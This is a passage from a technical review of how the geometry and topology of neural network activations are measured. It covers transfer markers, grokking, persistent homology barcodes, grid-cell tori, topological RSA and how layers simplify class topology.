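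The designs without a prediction offer some further support. If the 67 covers all 20 designs, the newer weights won 27 of the 54 comparisons on these six designs. On the 13 designs where the markers favoured the older weights, the older weights won 84 of 117, so the markers do seem to identify designs whose newer weights transfer badly. But eight of those 13 designs are RegNets. The markers' predictions were correct in 58 of 72 comparisons on the RegNets and 34 of 54 on the other designs with a prediction. If the RegNets' newer weights share a training recipe that happens to hurt transfer, the eight RegNets are closer to one observation than to eight.

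The results for the three vision transformers in the table suggest that the markers may not be reliable for other kinds of network. The markers were right in 12 of 27 comparisons, and in only one of nine for the largest transformer. That transformer's newer weights had a clearly lower effective dimension and utility, yet they identified plant and animal species with 70% accuracy, compared with 60% for the older weights.

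Effective dimension and utility weren't special, either, since the other geometric markers and pairs of markers that Chou and colleagues tried scored between 62% and 76%. When they continued training the whole network on flowers or cars, instead of training only a new readout, the older and newer weights eventually performed about equally well, although the older ones sometimes learned faster. The markers are therefore most relevant when developers plan to keep the network frozen.

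### When does compression help?

Ansuini and colleagues found that a lower dimension was associated with better performance, and Chou and colleagues found the opposite, but they measured different things. Ansuini and colleagues estimated the dimension of all the classes together and tested the networks on new pictures of the same classes. Chou and colleagues measured the variation within each class and tested the networks on classes they had never learned.

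Shrinking the differences between one aeroplane and another helps a network that only has to separate birds from aeroplanes, but it hurts if someone later wants to identify the type of aeroplane, because the new readout depends on those differences. The results for the published networks fit this explanation. ImageNet's categories already include more than a hundred breeds of dog, and on a dataset of cat and dog breeds the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy did better for 11 of the 14 designs. On a dataset of flowers they did better for only one.

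Chou and colleagues also tested their CIFAR-10 networks on pictures of the same ten classes with added noise, fog or other damage. Ordinary test accuracy best predicted performance on these pictures, though not fully reliably, and the link with effective dimension disappeared. Damaged pictures are also out-of-distribution, but the network still has to distinguish the classes it was trained on. "Out-of-distribution" is therefore too broad a category for any one marker, and we need to know whether the inputs or the task has changed.

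How much compression is too much probably also depends on the original training. Chou and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Galanti and colleagues that even collapsed representations can work for new classes if the network was trained on many classes with many examples of each. *Optimal Representation Size* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion in a simplified mathematical model. It derives sharp thresholds at which compressing a pretrained representation starts to help with a later task, and the thresholds depend on the structure of both the original data and the new task.

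The image results don't fully carry over to language models, where a higher dimension doesn't always mean better performance on unfamiliar data. Li and colleagues found that training a model on example instructions and answers increased its effective rank and improved its performance on similar examples, but made it less robust on different ones.

### Generalisation that arrives late

Geometry can also be used to monitor a network during training, especially when accuracy is misleading. In grokking, a network soon gets every training example right but stays near chance on new ones until much later, when its accuracy on them suddenly rises. Some researchers have explained this as a switch from lazy learning, in which the hidden layers barely change, to rich learning.

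*Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on three mathematical tasks, including adding two numbers and giving the remainder after dividing by 113. The study tracked the critical dimension, the smallest number of dimensions in which the classes usually remain separable. If the hidden layers did not improve before the jump in accuracy, the critical dimension should stay level until the jump and then drop. In every task and type of network, it began falling earlier. Between 20% and 80% of the total fall on training data came before the jump, as did between 5% and 50% of the fall on test data. The layers were therefore already improving before the jump, though in some cases only slightly on new examples.

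The final readout was limiting how well the networks generalised. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues compared the last hidden layer's similarity table with an ideal table based only on the labels. The closer the match, the faster training moves the readout towards correct answers. Before accuracy on new examples jumped, the match was much better for training examples than for new ones, so training favoured a readout that worked on the training examples. The gap closed as accuracy on new examples rose. The gap was much smaller in comparable networks that didn't grok.

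The same measures showed that one case of grokking was mostly an artefact. In 2022 Liu and colleagues produced delayed generalisation on handwritten digits by greatly enlarging the starting weights and using only 1,000 of the 60,000 training pictures. The network reached about 80% accuracy, whereas a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, easily reaches nearly 98% on the same task. During the delay, the network's critical dimension rose and a freshly trained linear readout became less accurate, so the representation was getting worse. With ordinary starting weights and the full training set, both the delay and the deterioration disappeared.

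In double descent, test error falls, rises and then falls again during training. In one example, researchers induced it by mislabelling some training images. The critical dimension rose while test accuracy was dropping. A new readout trained on the layer with correct labels was more accurate than the network's own, so the layer still contained information that the network was failing to use. Double descent did not occur without the wrong labels.

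A falling critical dimension during training could be an early sign that a network is learning something general while its test accuracy is still flat. To use it to predict generalisation, we would also need to know how often it falls in networks that memorise their training data and never generalise.

### Markers and causes

Chou and colleagues compare their markers to biomarkers in medicine. Doctors linked cholesterol to heart disease well before anyone had mapped how the body processes fats, and the measurement was useful in the meantime. On this view, we can tell that a network is likely to fail without working out every step of its computation.

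I think the cholesterol analogy justifies prediction without explanation, because a developer choosing between two sets of weights only needs to know which will work better. But doctors trust cholesterol as a marker because researchers checked it in many varied patients, and 14 pairs of weights, more than half from one family, are much weaker evidence. A marker also has to add to what we can find out more simply. Anyone who has labelled pictures from the new task can train a linear readout and measure its accuracy directly, so the markers matter most when the future task is unknown.

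The analogy also shows that changing a marker need not change the underlying condition. A fever is good evidence of an infection, but cooling the patient doesn't remove it. Similarly, forcing a network to have a higher effective dimension might fill its layers with noise and leave it no better at recognising aircraft. In Kulkarni and colleagues' models, a training setting can change a network's dimension without reliably improving its performance.

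To test whether low dimension causes poor transfer, researchers would have to change the dimension while holding the rest of the training fixed, which Chou and colleagues propose as future work. They also cite a 2023 experiment by Zhu and colleagues that comes close to this test. Training networks to use more varied and less correlated features improved their performance on out-of-distribution images and videos. This makes a causal role more plausible, but effective dimension depends on more than the correlation between features.

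## How are holes and loops in activations measured?

A closed ring and a ring with a gap both have an intrinsic dimension of 1, so measures of dimension can't show whether a network's ring of months closes between December and January. Topological methods can, because they count loops. The most common one for a cloud of points is persistent homology, which joins points within a given distance of each other and records which loops and other holes appear and disappear as that distance grows.

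### Raising the threshold

Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera (2023) describe the usual procedure in their survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis*. We choose a threshold distance and link every two points that are no farther apart than that. We fill in the triangle between any three points that are all linked to one another, and the tetrahedron between any four. We then raise the threshold and repeat.

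The corners of a square with sides of length 1 make the smallest useful example.

| Threshold | Links | Filled triangles | Separate pieces | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| From 1 to just under 1.41 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.41 or more | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

At a threshold of 1, the four sides of the square appear, joining the corners into one piece and forming a loop. The loop stays empty until the threshold reaches √2, or about 1.41, which is the distance between opposite corners. The diagonals then appear, every three corners form a triangle, and the triangles cover the hole. The four triangles would enclose a cavity, like the faces of a triangular pyramid, but we fill that in too because all four corners are now linked.

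The Betti numbers of a shape are its counts of pieces, loops and cavities. We count a loop separately only if we can't build it from loops already counted. A torus, for example, has two independent loops, one around its tube and one around its central hole.

| Shape | Pieces | Loops | Cavities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Figure of eight | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Hollow sphere | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Torus | 1 | 2 | 1 |

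A cloud of points has different Betti numbers at different thresholds, so researchers draw a barcode, with one bar for each piece, loop or cavity. Each bar starts at the threshold where the feature appears (its birth) and ends where it disappears (its death). The bar's length is the feature's persistence. In the square's barcode, four bars for pieces start at 0. Three of them end at 1, when the pieces merge, and the fourth never ends. The only bar for a loop runs from 1 to 1.41, so the loop's persistence is 0.41.

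### Which loops are real?

The four corners might come from a ring or be random points from a solid disc. The barcode is the same either way, so we need more points to tell which. Twelve months spaced evenly around a ring of radius 1 produce a loop at a threshold of 0.52. It lasts until 1.73, when months a third of the ring apart, such as January, May and September, form a triangle across the middle. With 120 evenly spaced dates, the loop appears at 0.05 and still lasts until 1.73. If the points came from a solid disc, new ones would fill the middle, and any chance loops would get smaller as the gaps between points shrank.

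*A Universal Law of Large Numbers for Extreme Cycles* (2026) uses this difference to define "essential" loops, which come from the underlying shape and die at a scale that approaches a fixed value as the sample grows. It also works out how persistent the longest-lived chance loops become, which could lead to better tests for real loops.

In practice, many researchers use rules of thumb. Kang, Xu and Morozov (2021), in *Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System*, sort the loops by persistence and treat those above the largest gap as real. If the values are 1.2, 1.1, 0.2 and 0.15, there are two real loops. Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023), in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, turn the gap into a score. When they expect one loop, the score is

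s = (p₁ − p₂) / p₁,

where p₁ and p₂ are the persistences of the two longest-lived loops. They set the score to zero if no loop's death is at least 1.25 times its birth. The unit square passes this check with a ratio of 1.41, and since it has no second loop, it gets the highest possible score of 1. A high score is therefore weak evidence when there are only a few points.

A statistical test requires a baseline for what chance alone would produce. *On the Universality of Random Persistence Diagrams* (2022) explains how a known distribution for chance features would provide one. Bobrowski and Skraba have conjectured that the ratio of death to birth for these features follows a single distribution. *Beyond Signal and Noise* (2023) uses the conjecture to test each loop separately. However, a barcode may contain hundreds of loops, and about 5% of chance loops would pass at the customary 5% threshold.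 The standard correction divides the threshold by the number of loops, but then essentially no loop in a small point cloud passes.

### Noise and the choice of distance

Small errors in the positions of points change a barcode only slightly, but small errors in many units at once can hide a loop completely. If independent noise with a standard deviation of σ affects each of d units, the average squared distance between two points is

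(true distance)² + 2dσ².

Noise can hide a loop when there are many units. Suppose a ring has radius 1 and the noise in each unit has a standard deviation of 0.25. With two units, two noisy copies of the same point are typically 0.5 apart, and points on opposite sides of the ring are 2.1 apart. With 50 units, those distances are 2.5 and 3.2, so a threshold high enough to link neighbouring points is close to linking all of them. Damrich and colleagues tested this with 1,000 points and detected no persistent loop using straight-line distance once there were more than about 30 dimensions.

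An artificial network usually produces the same activation vector each time it receives the same input, so it has no measurement noise. But two sentences about March differ in many ways unrelated to the month, and this variation can hide a ring of months just as measurement noise can.

Damrich and colleagues recommend replacing straight-line distance with distances based on a random walk along links between each point and its nearest neighbours. One of these, the effective resistance, depends on how many steps the walk takes on average to get from one point to another and back, with a correction for how many neighbours each point has. If noise creates one false link across the ring, the shortest route between the two sides becomes much shorter, but the walk rarely crosses that link, so the effective resistance changes little. With it, they detected the ring at noise levels where straight-line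 distance failed, but it did no better than straight-line distance on a torus with 1,000 points.

Damrich and colleagues also tested the methods on six datasets of gene activity in single cells, where biologists already knew what loops to expect, such as the cell division cycle. Distances based on random walks did best overall. Some methods found persistent loops that were probably wrong, so the researchers checked which cells made up each loop instead of relying on the barcode alone.

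In principle, stretching a shape doesn't change its topology, but we have to choose a distance to calculate the topology of activations, and a different choice can change the Betti numbers we find. *HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025) uses cosine distance for neural networks by default, which depends only on the angle between two activation vectors. Athreya and Rosen chose it because they expect a vector's direction to carry more of its meaning than its length does.

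### The cost of counting holes

A thousand points have about 166 million possible triangles and 41 billion possible groups of four. According to Damrich and colleagues, the time to find loops grows in the worst case with the sixth power of the number of points, and the time to find cavities grows with the ninth power, so doubling the number of points could multiply the time by 64 for loops and by 512 for cavities. Researchers often analyse a sample of the points or leave out cavities, as *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) does.

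Counting only pieces takes much less computation. Athreya and Rosen do this because they want to know whether a network separates its classes, whereas a loop would describe the shape of one class. They acknowledge that the bars for pieces contain essentially the same information as single-linkage clustering, an older method that repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. They mainly add a way to see which labelled inputs belong to each piece and how this changes between layers.

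Being in separate pieces is also different from being linearly separable. Two nested rings are separate pieces, but no straight line can divide them. A line can divide two classes that touch along a straight edge, even though together they form a single piece.

### Mapper

Mapper, which Singh and colleagues introduced in 2007, draws a simplified map of a cloud instead of counting its holes. We first choose a quantity to sort the points by, such as their position along the direction with the most variance. We divide its range into overlapping intervals and cluster the points within each interval. Each cluster becomes a dot on the map, and we link two dots if their clusters share any points.

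Suppose we sort the points of a ring from left to right and divide them into three overlapping intervals. The left and right intervals each contain one cluster, but the middle interval contains two, at the top and bottom of the ring. Each middle cluster overlaps both the left and right ones, so the map is a loop of four dots.

Athreya and Rosen report that researchers have used Mapper to explore the activations of a single layer and to show how further training reorganises a language model's representations of words. The map depends on the sorting quantity, the intervals and the clustering method. If the intervals are too narrow, the map may break into fragments. Ballester and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Liu and colleagues in which Mapper produced too many tiny pieces to be useful, so Liu's team developed a version that merges the smallest ones.

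### Activations, connections and decision regions

Papers on the "topology of a neural network" may be about any of three different objects. The first is the cloud of activation vectors, as in the examples so far. The second is the graph of connections, with units as nodes and weights as edges. The third is a decision region, the set of all inputs to which a classifier gives the same label.

*Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yeh and Yang, 2025) studies the connections between units. In a static graph, the strength of a link is the size of its weight, so the graph is the same for every input. In an activation graph, the strength is the size of the weight times the activity of the sending unit. For example, a weight of −2 and an activity of 3 give a strength of 6, and the strength is 0 if the unit is silent. Yeh and Yang use such graphs to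 detect inputs unlike the training data.

One method adds the strongest links between two layers first and counts only the connected pieces. Such a graph can also contain loops, because two units that both connect to the same two units in the next layer form a loop of four links, so it is wrong to skip loops on the grounds that they can't occur. The graph can't contain triangles, however, so the usual procedure, which fills in loops with triangles, would never fill these in.

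Ballester and colleagues illustrate decision regions with a three-label classifier. One label's region has a hole and a separate island, while the other two have bulges caused by outliers in the training data. Persistent homology can detect the island and the hole but not the bulges, because pushing a boundary outwards doesn't change the region's topology.

A finding about one of these objects needn't hold for the others. For example, if we rotate a hidden layer in a network without nonlinear steps and adjust the weights to compensate, the cloud's shape and the network's decision regions stay the same, but the connection strengths change.

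### The torus in grid cells

The best-known success of persistent homology comes from neuroscience, in the study of grid cells, which help animals keep track of where they are. Each grid cell fires at many places that form a regular hexagonal pattern across the floor, and cells with the same spacing are grouped into a module. When a rat moves by one full spacing in either of two independent directions, every cell in the module returns to roughly its earlier activity, like a video game character who leaves one side of the screen and reappears on the other. The module's activity should therefore form a torus.

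Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) tested this prediction in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*. They recorded 7,671 cells in three rats and identified six modules. For each module, they kept the 15,000 moments with the most activity, reduced the data to the six directions with the most variance, and selected 1,200 representative points. While the rats searched an open box for food, all six barcodes had four long bars, one for a single connected piece, two for loops and one for a cavity.

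To test whether chance could explain these bars, Gardner and colleagues shifted each cell's activity in time by a different random amount, which preserved its firing pattern but broke its coordination with the other cells. The four original bars lasted longer than any of the corresponding bars in 1,000 shuffled versions. But they call this test a heuristic, because the statistics of barcodes are not well established.

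Other shapes, such as a hollow sphere with two rings attached, have the same Betti numbers as a torus. Gardner and colleagues therefore used the two loops to assign the activity at each moment a pair of coordinates on a torus. Most cells fired at just one place on it, and they kept nearly the same place when the rats moved to a wheel-shaped track. In five of six modules, position on the torus predicted the cells' activity better than the rat's position in the box.

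The floor of a box has no loops, so the activity didn't simply copy the shape of the room. The torus also appeared during dreaming (REM) sleep in five modules and during deep sleep in four. This is evidence that connections among the cells maintain the torus, because sight and movement aren't coordinating the cells while a rat sleeps. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* later found the torus even when the animals' behaviour was one-dimensional.

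The one module with no torus in either kind of sleep had only 72 cells suitable for the analysis. In simulations by Kang and colleagues, about 20 idealised cells were enough to find the torus reliably. With realistic randomness in the cells' firing, it took about 80, and they warn that real recordings may need many more. A missing torus may therefore mean only that the recording included too few cells.

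di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) reanalysed the recordings in *The role of oscillations in grid cells’ toroidal topology* and replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a score from 0 to 1. They compare each barcode with an ideal version of itself, which keeps the two longest bars for loops and the longest for a cavity but shrinks the others. One of the clearest modules scored 0.78 for its loops and 0.83 for its cavity, while the module with 72 cells scored 0.60 and 0.34, although it had passed the shuffling test. In another module, including cells that also respond to the direction of the rat's head lowered the score for loops from 0.75 to 0.23.

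di Sarra and colleagues also found that shifting the timing of individual spikes by a few tenths of a second destroyed the torus but hardly affected the cells' hexagonal patterns. In their simulations, independent cells produced a clear torus if brain rhythms modulated their firing. A torus in an awake, moving rat is thus weak evidence for connections between grid cells, and the argument for those connections depends much more on the results from sleep.

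This approach worked partly because theorists had predicted a specific shape. Gardner and colleagues could look for two loops and one cavity, and check the result against the rat's behaviour. Researchers rarely have a prediction this precise for a layer of an artificial network, which makes an unexpected loop harder to interpret.

### Topological RSA

Betti numbers also don't depend on which input is where, so a ring with the months in scrambled order has the same Betti numbers as one with the months in the right order. Lin and Kriegeskorte's topological RSA takes into account which inputs are neighbours. Like ordinary RSA, it compares two systems' tables of distances, but it first removes the differences among very small distances, which may be noise, and among very large ones, which Lin and Kriegeskorte suspect are accidental.

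They rank all the distances in a table from 0 (smallest) to 1 (largest), and choose a lower bound l and an upper bound u. A distance with rank r becomes

0 if r ≤ l,

(r − l) / (u − l) if r is between l and u,

1 if r ≥ u.

With l = 0.40 and u = 0.65, for example, a distance in the middle of the ranking (0.50) becomes (0.50 − 0.40) / 0.25 = 0.4. Setting l to 0 and u to 1 leaves the ranks unchanged, as in ordinary RSA with rank correlation. Moving the bounds closer together leaves little information beyond which inputs are neighbours.

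Lin and Kriegeskorte tested the method on brain scans of 24 people who looked at 62 pictures. They took one person's distance table for one of eight visual regions and tried to identify the region by finding the most similar average table from the other 23 people. The bounds 0.40 and 0.65 gave the highest accuracy. At that setting, about 470 of the 1,891 distances keep a value between 0 and 1, and the rest become 0 or 1. But many other settings did nearly as well, and settings that emphasised topology did not differ significantly from those that emphasised geometry (P = 0.434). Settings that preserved only the closest neighbours did significantly worse than either.

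Lin and Kriegeskorte then tried to identify layers in ten copies of an image classifier, each trained from different random weights. With little noise in the distances, the settings that emphasised topology and those that emphasised geometry again did about equally well. At noise levels of 0.2 and above, the settings that emphasised geometry did better, which counts against the hope that topology would be more robust to noise. They conclude that topological RSA matches ordinary RSA at these tasks but doesn't outperform it, and they don't recommend replacing geometry with topology in general. The results do suggest that we can discard most of the detail in the distances and still keep most of the information that distinguishes one region or layer from another.

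The method is more useful when a theory predicts a topology but not exact distances. If we predict only that the months form a closed ring, many tables of distances would fit, and we would have to choose one to use ordinary RSA. However, the Betti numbers would not show whether the ring is uneven. Lin and Kriegeskorte give the example of tilted lines, where the brain may represent angles near horizontal and vertical more precisely than others. The distances would reveal the extra precision, but the Betti numbers would not, because the responses would still form a ring.

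## Do layers simplify the shape of their data?

Persistent homology can also compare the layers of a single network. A classifier may start with classes that surround each other or interlock, and it has to end with classes that a flat boundary can separate. To get there, it may have to fill holes or merge pieces in the data. Whether it can depends on how many units each layer has and on the activation function, the simple function each unit applies to its summed input.

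### A class in the middle

In *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology*, Olah (2014) gives an example with one input number, x. Class A fills the interval from −1/3 to 1/3. Class B lies on both sides of it, from −1 to −2/3 and from 2/3 to 1.

Suppose the network has one hidden unit with a monotonic activation function, one that never changes direction. Such a unit can stretch the line, squash it or flip it, but A still lies between the two parts of B. The readout can cut the line in only one place, so it can't separate A from B. Adding more layers of one unit each doesn't help, because each layer also keeps or reverses the order of the points.

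With two units in the layer, the problem is easy. One unit switches on when x is above −1/2 and the other when x is above 1/2.

| Part of the line | First unit | Second unit | First minus second | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to −2/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| −1/3 to 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | A |
| 2/3 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | B |

The line now bends through a plane, and a straight cut can separate its middle from both ends.

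The two-dimensional version is a disc inside a ring. Class A contains all points less than 1/3 from the centre, and class B contains all points between 2/3 and 1 from it. Olah argues that no network can classify every point correctly unless some layer has at least three units, however many layers there are. He considers one two-unit layer at a time. Its weights form a two-by-two matrix, which may or may not be invertible. If it isn't, the layer flattens the plane onto a line or a point. The disc then lands on part of the ring, and no later layer can separate the overlapping points.

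If a layer's weight matrix is invertible and its activation function is continuous and never gives two inputs the same output, the layer is a homeomorphism, a continuous map with a continuous inverse. It can bend and stretch the plane but can't tear it or glue points together. The ring therefore still surrounds the disc, and no straight line can separate them. A third unit makes separation possible because the layer can then lift the disc out of the plane of the ring.

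The argument therefore assumes that no layer has more units than there are inputs, that each layer passes its activity only to the next one, and that the final readout is linear. It covers activation functions such as tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. It also assumes that the network classifies every point of both shapes correctly. A training set is only a sample, with small gaps all around the ring, and a narrow network could in principle pull the disc out through one of them. Olah expects networks to do something similar, stretching the tangled part very thin and misclassifying a few points. In the essay's example, a network with two hidden units reached 80% accuracy.

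### Collapsing and folding

Olah's proof doesn't cover the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the most common activation function of the past decade, which replaces negative totals with zero. ReLU maps both −1 and −5 to 0, so it isn't a homeomorphism and can change Betti numbers. If a layer moves two separate discs to where both units' totals are negative, ReLU collapses both discs to the point (0, 0), leaving one piece instead of two. A ring in the same place would lose its loop.

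Ren and Lim (2026) prove in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* that the limit holds for every continuous monotonic activation function, including ReLU. Pandey (2023) concludes in *Topological understanding of Neural Networks* that ReLU networks escape the limit, but a network that collapses the ring this way also collapses the disc inside it, and the classes become identical.

Their proof uses the winding number. If we stand at a point in the disc and watch someone walk once around the ring, we make one full turn, so the winding number is 1. If a straight line separated us from the walker's whole path, we would turn one way and then back, and the winding number would be 0. To separate the classes, the network has to change the winding number from 1 to 0.

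We can apply ReLU gradually by sliding every point in a straight line from its old position to its new one. Because ReLU is monotonic, two points keep their order along each axis during the slide, so they can't meet before the end. If a disc point and a ring point meet at the end, no later layer can separate them. Otherwise, the ring never passes over a disc point. Its winding number around a disc point is a whole number and can't change without such a crossing, so it is still 1.

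To get the disc out of the ring without a wider layer, a network has to fold the plane. Replacing each coordinate with its absolute value folds the plane twice, like a napkin, and leaves everything in one quarter of it. The two coordinates of a point in the disc then add up to at most 0.47, while those of a point in the ring add up to at least 0.67, so a straight line separates them. A single ReLU can't make such a fold, but a ReLU with a skip connection can. A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, and

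|x| = x + 2 ReLU(−x).

For x = −3, this gives −3 + 6 = 3. Two ReLU units per coordinate also work, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but they make the layer wider. According to Ren and Lim, attention, which combines information from different tokens in a transformer, can produce a similar fold. So can non-monotonic activation functions such as GELU, which dips slightly before it rises.

They tested this in three dimensions using two interlocking rings and networks with three units per layer. They trained 30 networks of each kind at each depth. Guessing would get 50% right.

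| Layers | ReLU, average | ReLU, best | GELU, average | GELU, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84.3% | 92.8% | 89.3% | 92.9% |
| 5 | 77.1% | 92.5% | 90.0% | 100% |
| 12 | 57.7% | 91.6% | 91.2% | 100% |
| 20 | 50.3% | 54.4% | 52.8% | 90.1% |

No ReLU network exceeded 92.8%, and adding layers lowered the average because very deep narrow networks are hard to train. In a separate comparison, ReLU networks with skip connections reached 100% at every depth from three to eight layers.

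Sometimes the barrier barely reduces accuracy. When Ren and Lim linked two hollow spheres in five dimensions, the best ReLU network with five units per layer was 98.6% accurate, because it has to make errors only near where the spheres interlock. With 50 linked pairs, accuracy fell to 80.2% for the best ReLU network and 84.8% for the best GELU network. Skip connections hardly helped in that case, giving 80.9%, although in theory they remove the barrier.

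There is also weak evidence that classes of real pictures are linked. Ren and Lim reduced the pictures in CIFAR-10 to three dimensions and searched for loops in one class that interlock with loops in another. They found links between deer and dogs in 91% of the searches, and between frogs and ships in 18%. In networks without skip connections, the best non-monotonic activation function was more accurate than the best monotonic one by 1.2 percentage points on deer and dogs, and by 0.1 on frogs and ships. But the networks already got about 98% right on frogs and ships, which leaves little room for a difference. Any two interlocking loops can be separated in four dimensions, so a link in a three-dimensional projection is little evidence that the classes are linked in the pictures' original 3,072 dimensions. Ren and Lim call this result correlational.

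### Counting holes layer by layer

The best-known experiments on wider networks come from Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020), in *Topology of Deep Neural Networks*. They built three datasets with known Betti numbers, each with two entangled classes:

- nine discs, sitting in the nine holes of a larger disc;
- nine pairs of interlocking solid rings, with one ring of each pair in each class;
- nine nests, each with a ball inside a hollow sphere inside a larger hollow sphere, the middle sphere belonging to one class and the rest to the other.

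They trained networks with four to ten layers and mostly 15 to 50 units per layer, using tanh, ReLU or leaky ReLU. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative totals by a small number (here 0.2), whereas ReLU replaces them with zero. They kept only networks that correctly classified all the training points and about 99.99% of new ones, and they had at least 30 of these for each design. To estimate the Betti numbers, they linked each point to its nearest neighbours and measured the distance between two points as the number of links between them. They chose settings that gave the correct Betti numbers for the original data, then used the same settings in every layer.

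The Betti numbers fell from layer to layer in nearly all cases, usually until each class was a single piece without holes. They fell fastest with ReLU, more slowly with leaky ReLU and slowest with tanh, where they occasionally rose. The loops in the interlocking rings lasted longest. Most of the change came in the later layers, and in shallower networks an even larger share came in the last few layers. Networks that were too shallow often failed to reach the required accuracy.

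Naitzat and colleagues repeated the experiment with real data, including handwritten digits, where the task was to tell zeros from all the others. The table gives the sum of the Betti numbers for the zeros at the smallest of three thresholds.

| Activation function | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 525 | 408 | 266 | 156 | 9 |
| Leaky ReLU | 525 | 340 | 108 | 10 | 1 |
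| ReLU | 525 | 199 | 27 | 1 | 1 |

The pattern is much less clear at the other thresholds. At the middle threshold, the sum starts at only 6. With tanh, it falls to 1 by the third layer and then rises to 14 by the fifth. At the largest threshold, the zeros form a single piece without holes from the start, so there is nothing to simplify. Ballester and colleagues describe a later measure by Wheeler and colleagues that scores a layer's whole barcode, so it doesn't depend on a single threshold.

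### What do the counts measure?

Naitzat and colleagues conclude that networks work by changing topology, and that ReLU outperforms tanh because ReLU, unlike tanh, is not a homeomorphism. The counts can still fall in a tanh network, which they attribute to rounding. A computer stores only so many digits, so it rounds tanh(x) to exactly 1 when x is large enough, and points that differ in theory become identical. This happens once x is above about 19 with high precision, or above about 3.5 in a common 16-bit format.

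Rounding can't easily explain the leaky ReLU results, though, because leaky ReLU never levels off. It also never gives two different inputs the same output. In the digit experiment, every hidden layer had ten units, so each step from the first hidden layer to the last was a homeomorphism unless its weight matrix happened to be singular. The true Betti numbers should have stayed the same, but the estimate fell from 340 in the first layer to 1 in the eighth.

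The most likely reason is that the estimate depends on which points are close together. A layer can squeeze nine separate discs until the gaps between them are so small that points at the edge of one disc have neighbours in the next. The method then counts one piece, even though the layer hasn't joined the discs. A falling count therefore shows that the members of a class are moving closer together, but it doesn't by itself show a change in topology. This is similar to the shrinking of class manifolds that Cohen and colleagues measured with capacity.

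Some simplification was also bound to happen, because Naitzat and colleagues trained the networks until the output was close to 0 for one class and close to 1 for the other, so each class had to end up as one tight cluster. Their discovery was how the change is spread over the layers, and that it follows a similar course each time they train the same design.

### Loops that stay

A network doesn't have to remove holes to separate its classes. Paluzo-Hidalgo (2025), in *Latent Space Topology Evolution in Multilayer Perceptrons*, trained a network with three hidden units to distinguish two nested circles. It classified every point correctly, yet the hidden layer still contained two clear loops. The loops' bars ran from 0.12 to 0.72 and from 0.17 to 0.45 in the original data, and from 0.18 to 0.43 and from 0.20 to 0.42 in the hidden layer. The network had tilted and bent the circles in three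 dimensions so that a plane could pass between them.

Paluzo-Hidalgo also tracked individual loops from layer to layer and found that one of the two loops in the hidden layer was new and had replaced an original one. This is probably an artefact of the thresholds. The hidden layer used an S-shaped activation function and had more units than inputs, so unless its weights were degenerate, it was one-to-one and preserved both original loops.

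Paluzo-Hidalgo used the same method to choose a smaller network for classifying recordings of fetal heart rate and contractions as normal or worrying. In a network with four hidden layers, all the topological changes took place in the first three layers of the analysis, so Paluzo-Hidalgo trained a network with a single hidden layer instead, which reached 96% accuracy. By contrast, the changes in Naitzat and colleagues' networks came late.

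Networks that need to keep more information seem to simplify their data in later layers. In *Topological Simplification in Predictive Coding Networks*, Shaw, Li and colleagues (2026) studied networks in which neighbouring layers repeatedly adjust their activity to predict each other. Such a network can also run backwards, producing an example of a class from its label. They trained these networks on the nine discs and calculated the average layer at which the number of pieces fell, weighted by the size of each fall. For example, if the count drops from 9 to 5 at layer 2 and from 5 to 1 at layer 6, the average is layer 4.

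The predictive coding networks simplified the shape of their data 3.6 layers later, on average, than ordinary networks of the same design and accuracy. Larger predictive coding networks simplified it later than smaller ones. The later a network did so, the more realistic the examples it produced when run backwards (a correlation of −0.58 between how late it simplified and its error). Size could explain part of this correlation, since larger networks may also produce more realistic examples.

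This measure can't detect when a network makes its data more complicated, because it uses the lowest count so far. If the counts are 9, 4, 9 and 1, it records falls of 5 and 3 but not the rise between them.

Gutiérrez-del-Pozo, Rucco and Paluzo-Hidalgo (2026), in *Persistent Entropy as a Detector of Phase Transitions*, did find topology becoming more complicated, but over the course of training and in the weights instead of the activations. They treated each three-by-three filter of an image classifier as a point in nine dimensions and pooled the filters of 100 networks trained on handwritten digits. To summarise the barcode for loops, they used its persistent entropy,

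E = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …),

where pᵢ is the length of bar i as a share of the total length. One dominant loop gives a value near 0, two equal loops give 0.69, and 20 equal loops give 3.

In the first layer, the entropy dropped sharply within the first 500 training steps, as the filters became arranged around one loop. A second loop appeared after about 6,000 steps, when accuracy had already reached 99%. The entropy rose in the second layer, which began with a few dominant loops and had many of similar length from about step 3,000. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the first layer took about 11,000 steps to settle. These results are compatible with the falling counts in activations, because filters with a complicated arrangement can still separate classes. They show that a network can learn its task well without everything inside it becoming topologically simpler.

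### Does topology explain depth?

Naitzat and colleagues suggest that deep networks do well because complicated data take many layers to simplify. In *Topological Expressivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, Ergen and Grillo (2023) give this idea a mathematical basis by studying how large the Betti numbers of a classifier's decision regions can be.

Their construction works like a paper snowflake. If we fold a sheet several times and cut one hole, the unfolded sheet has many holes. With two inputs, a layer of eight ReLU units can fold a square along a four-by-four grid, stacking its 16 small squares. Each further layer of eight units folds the result again and multiplies the number of stacked squares by 16, so three layers give a stack of 4,096. Whatever pattern the last layers compute on the stack appears in every small square. In a network with one hidden layer, doubling the number of units raises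 the upper limit on the number of pieces only about fourfold.

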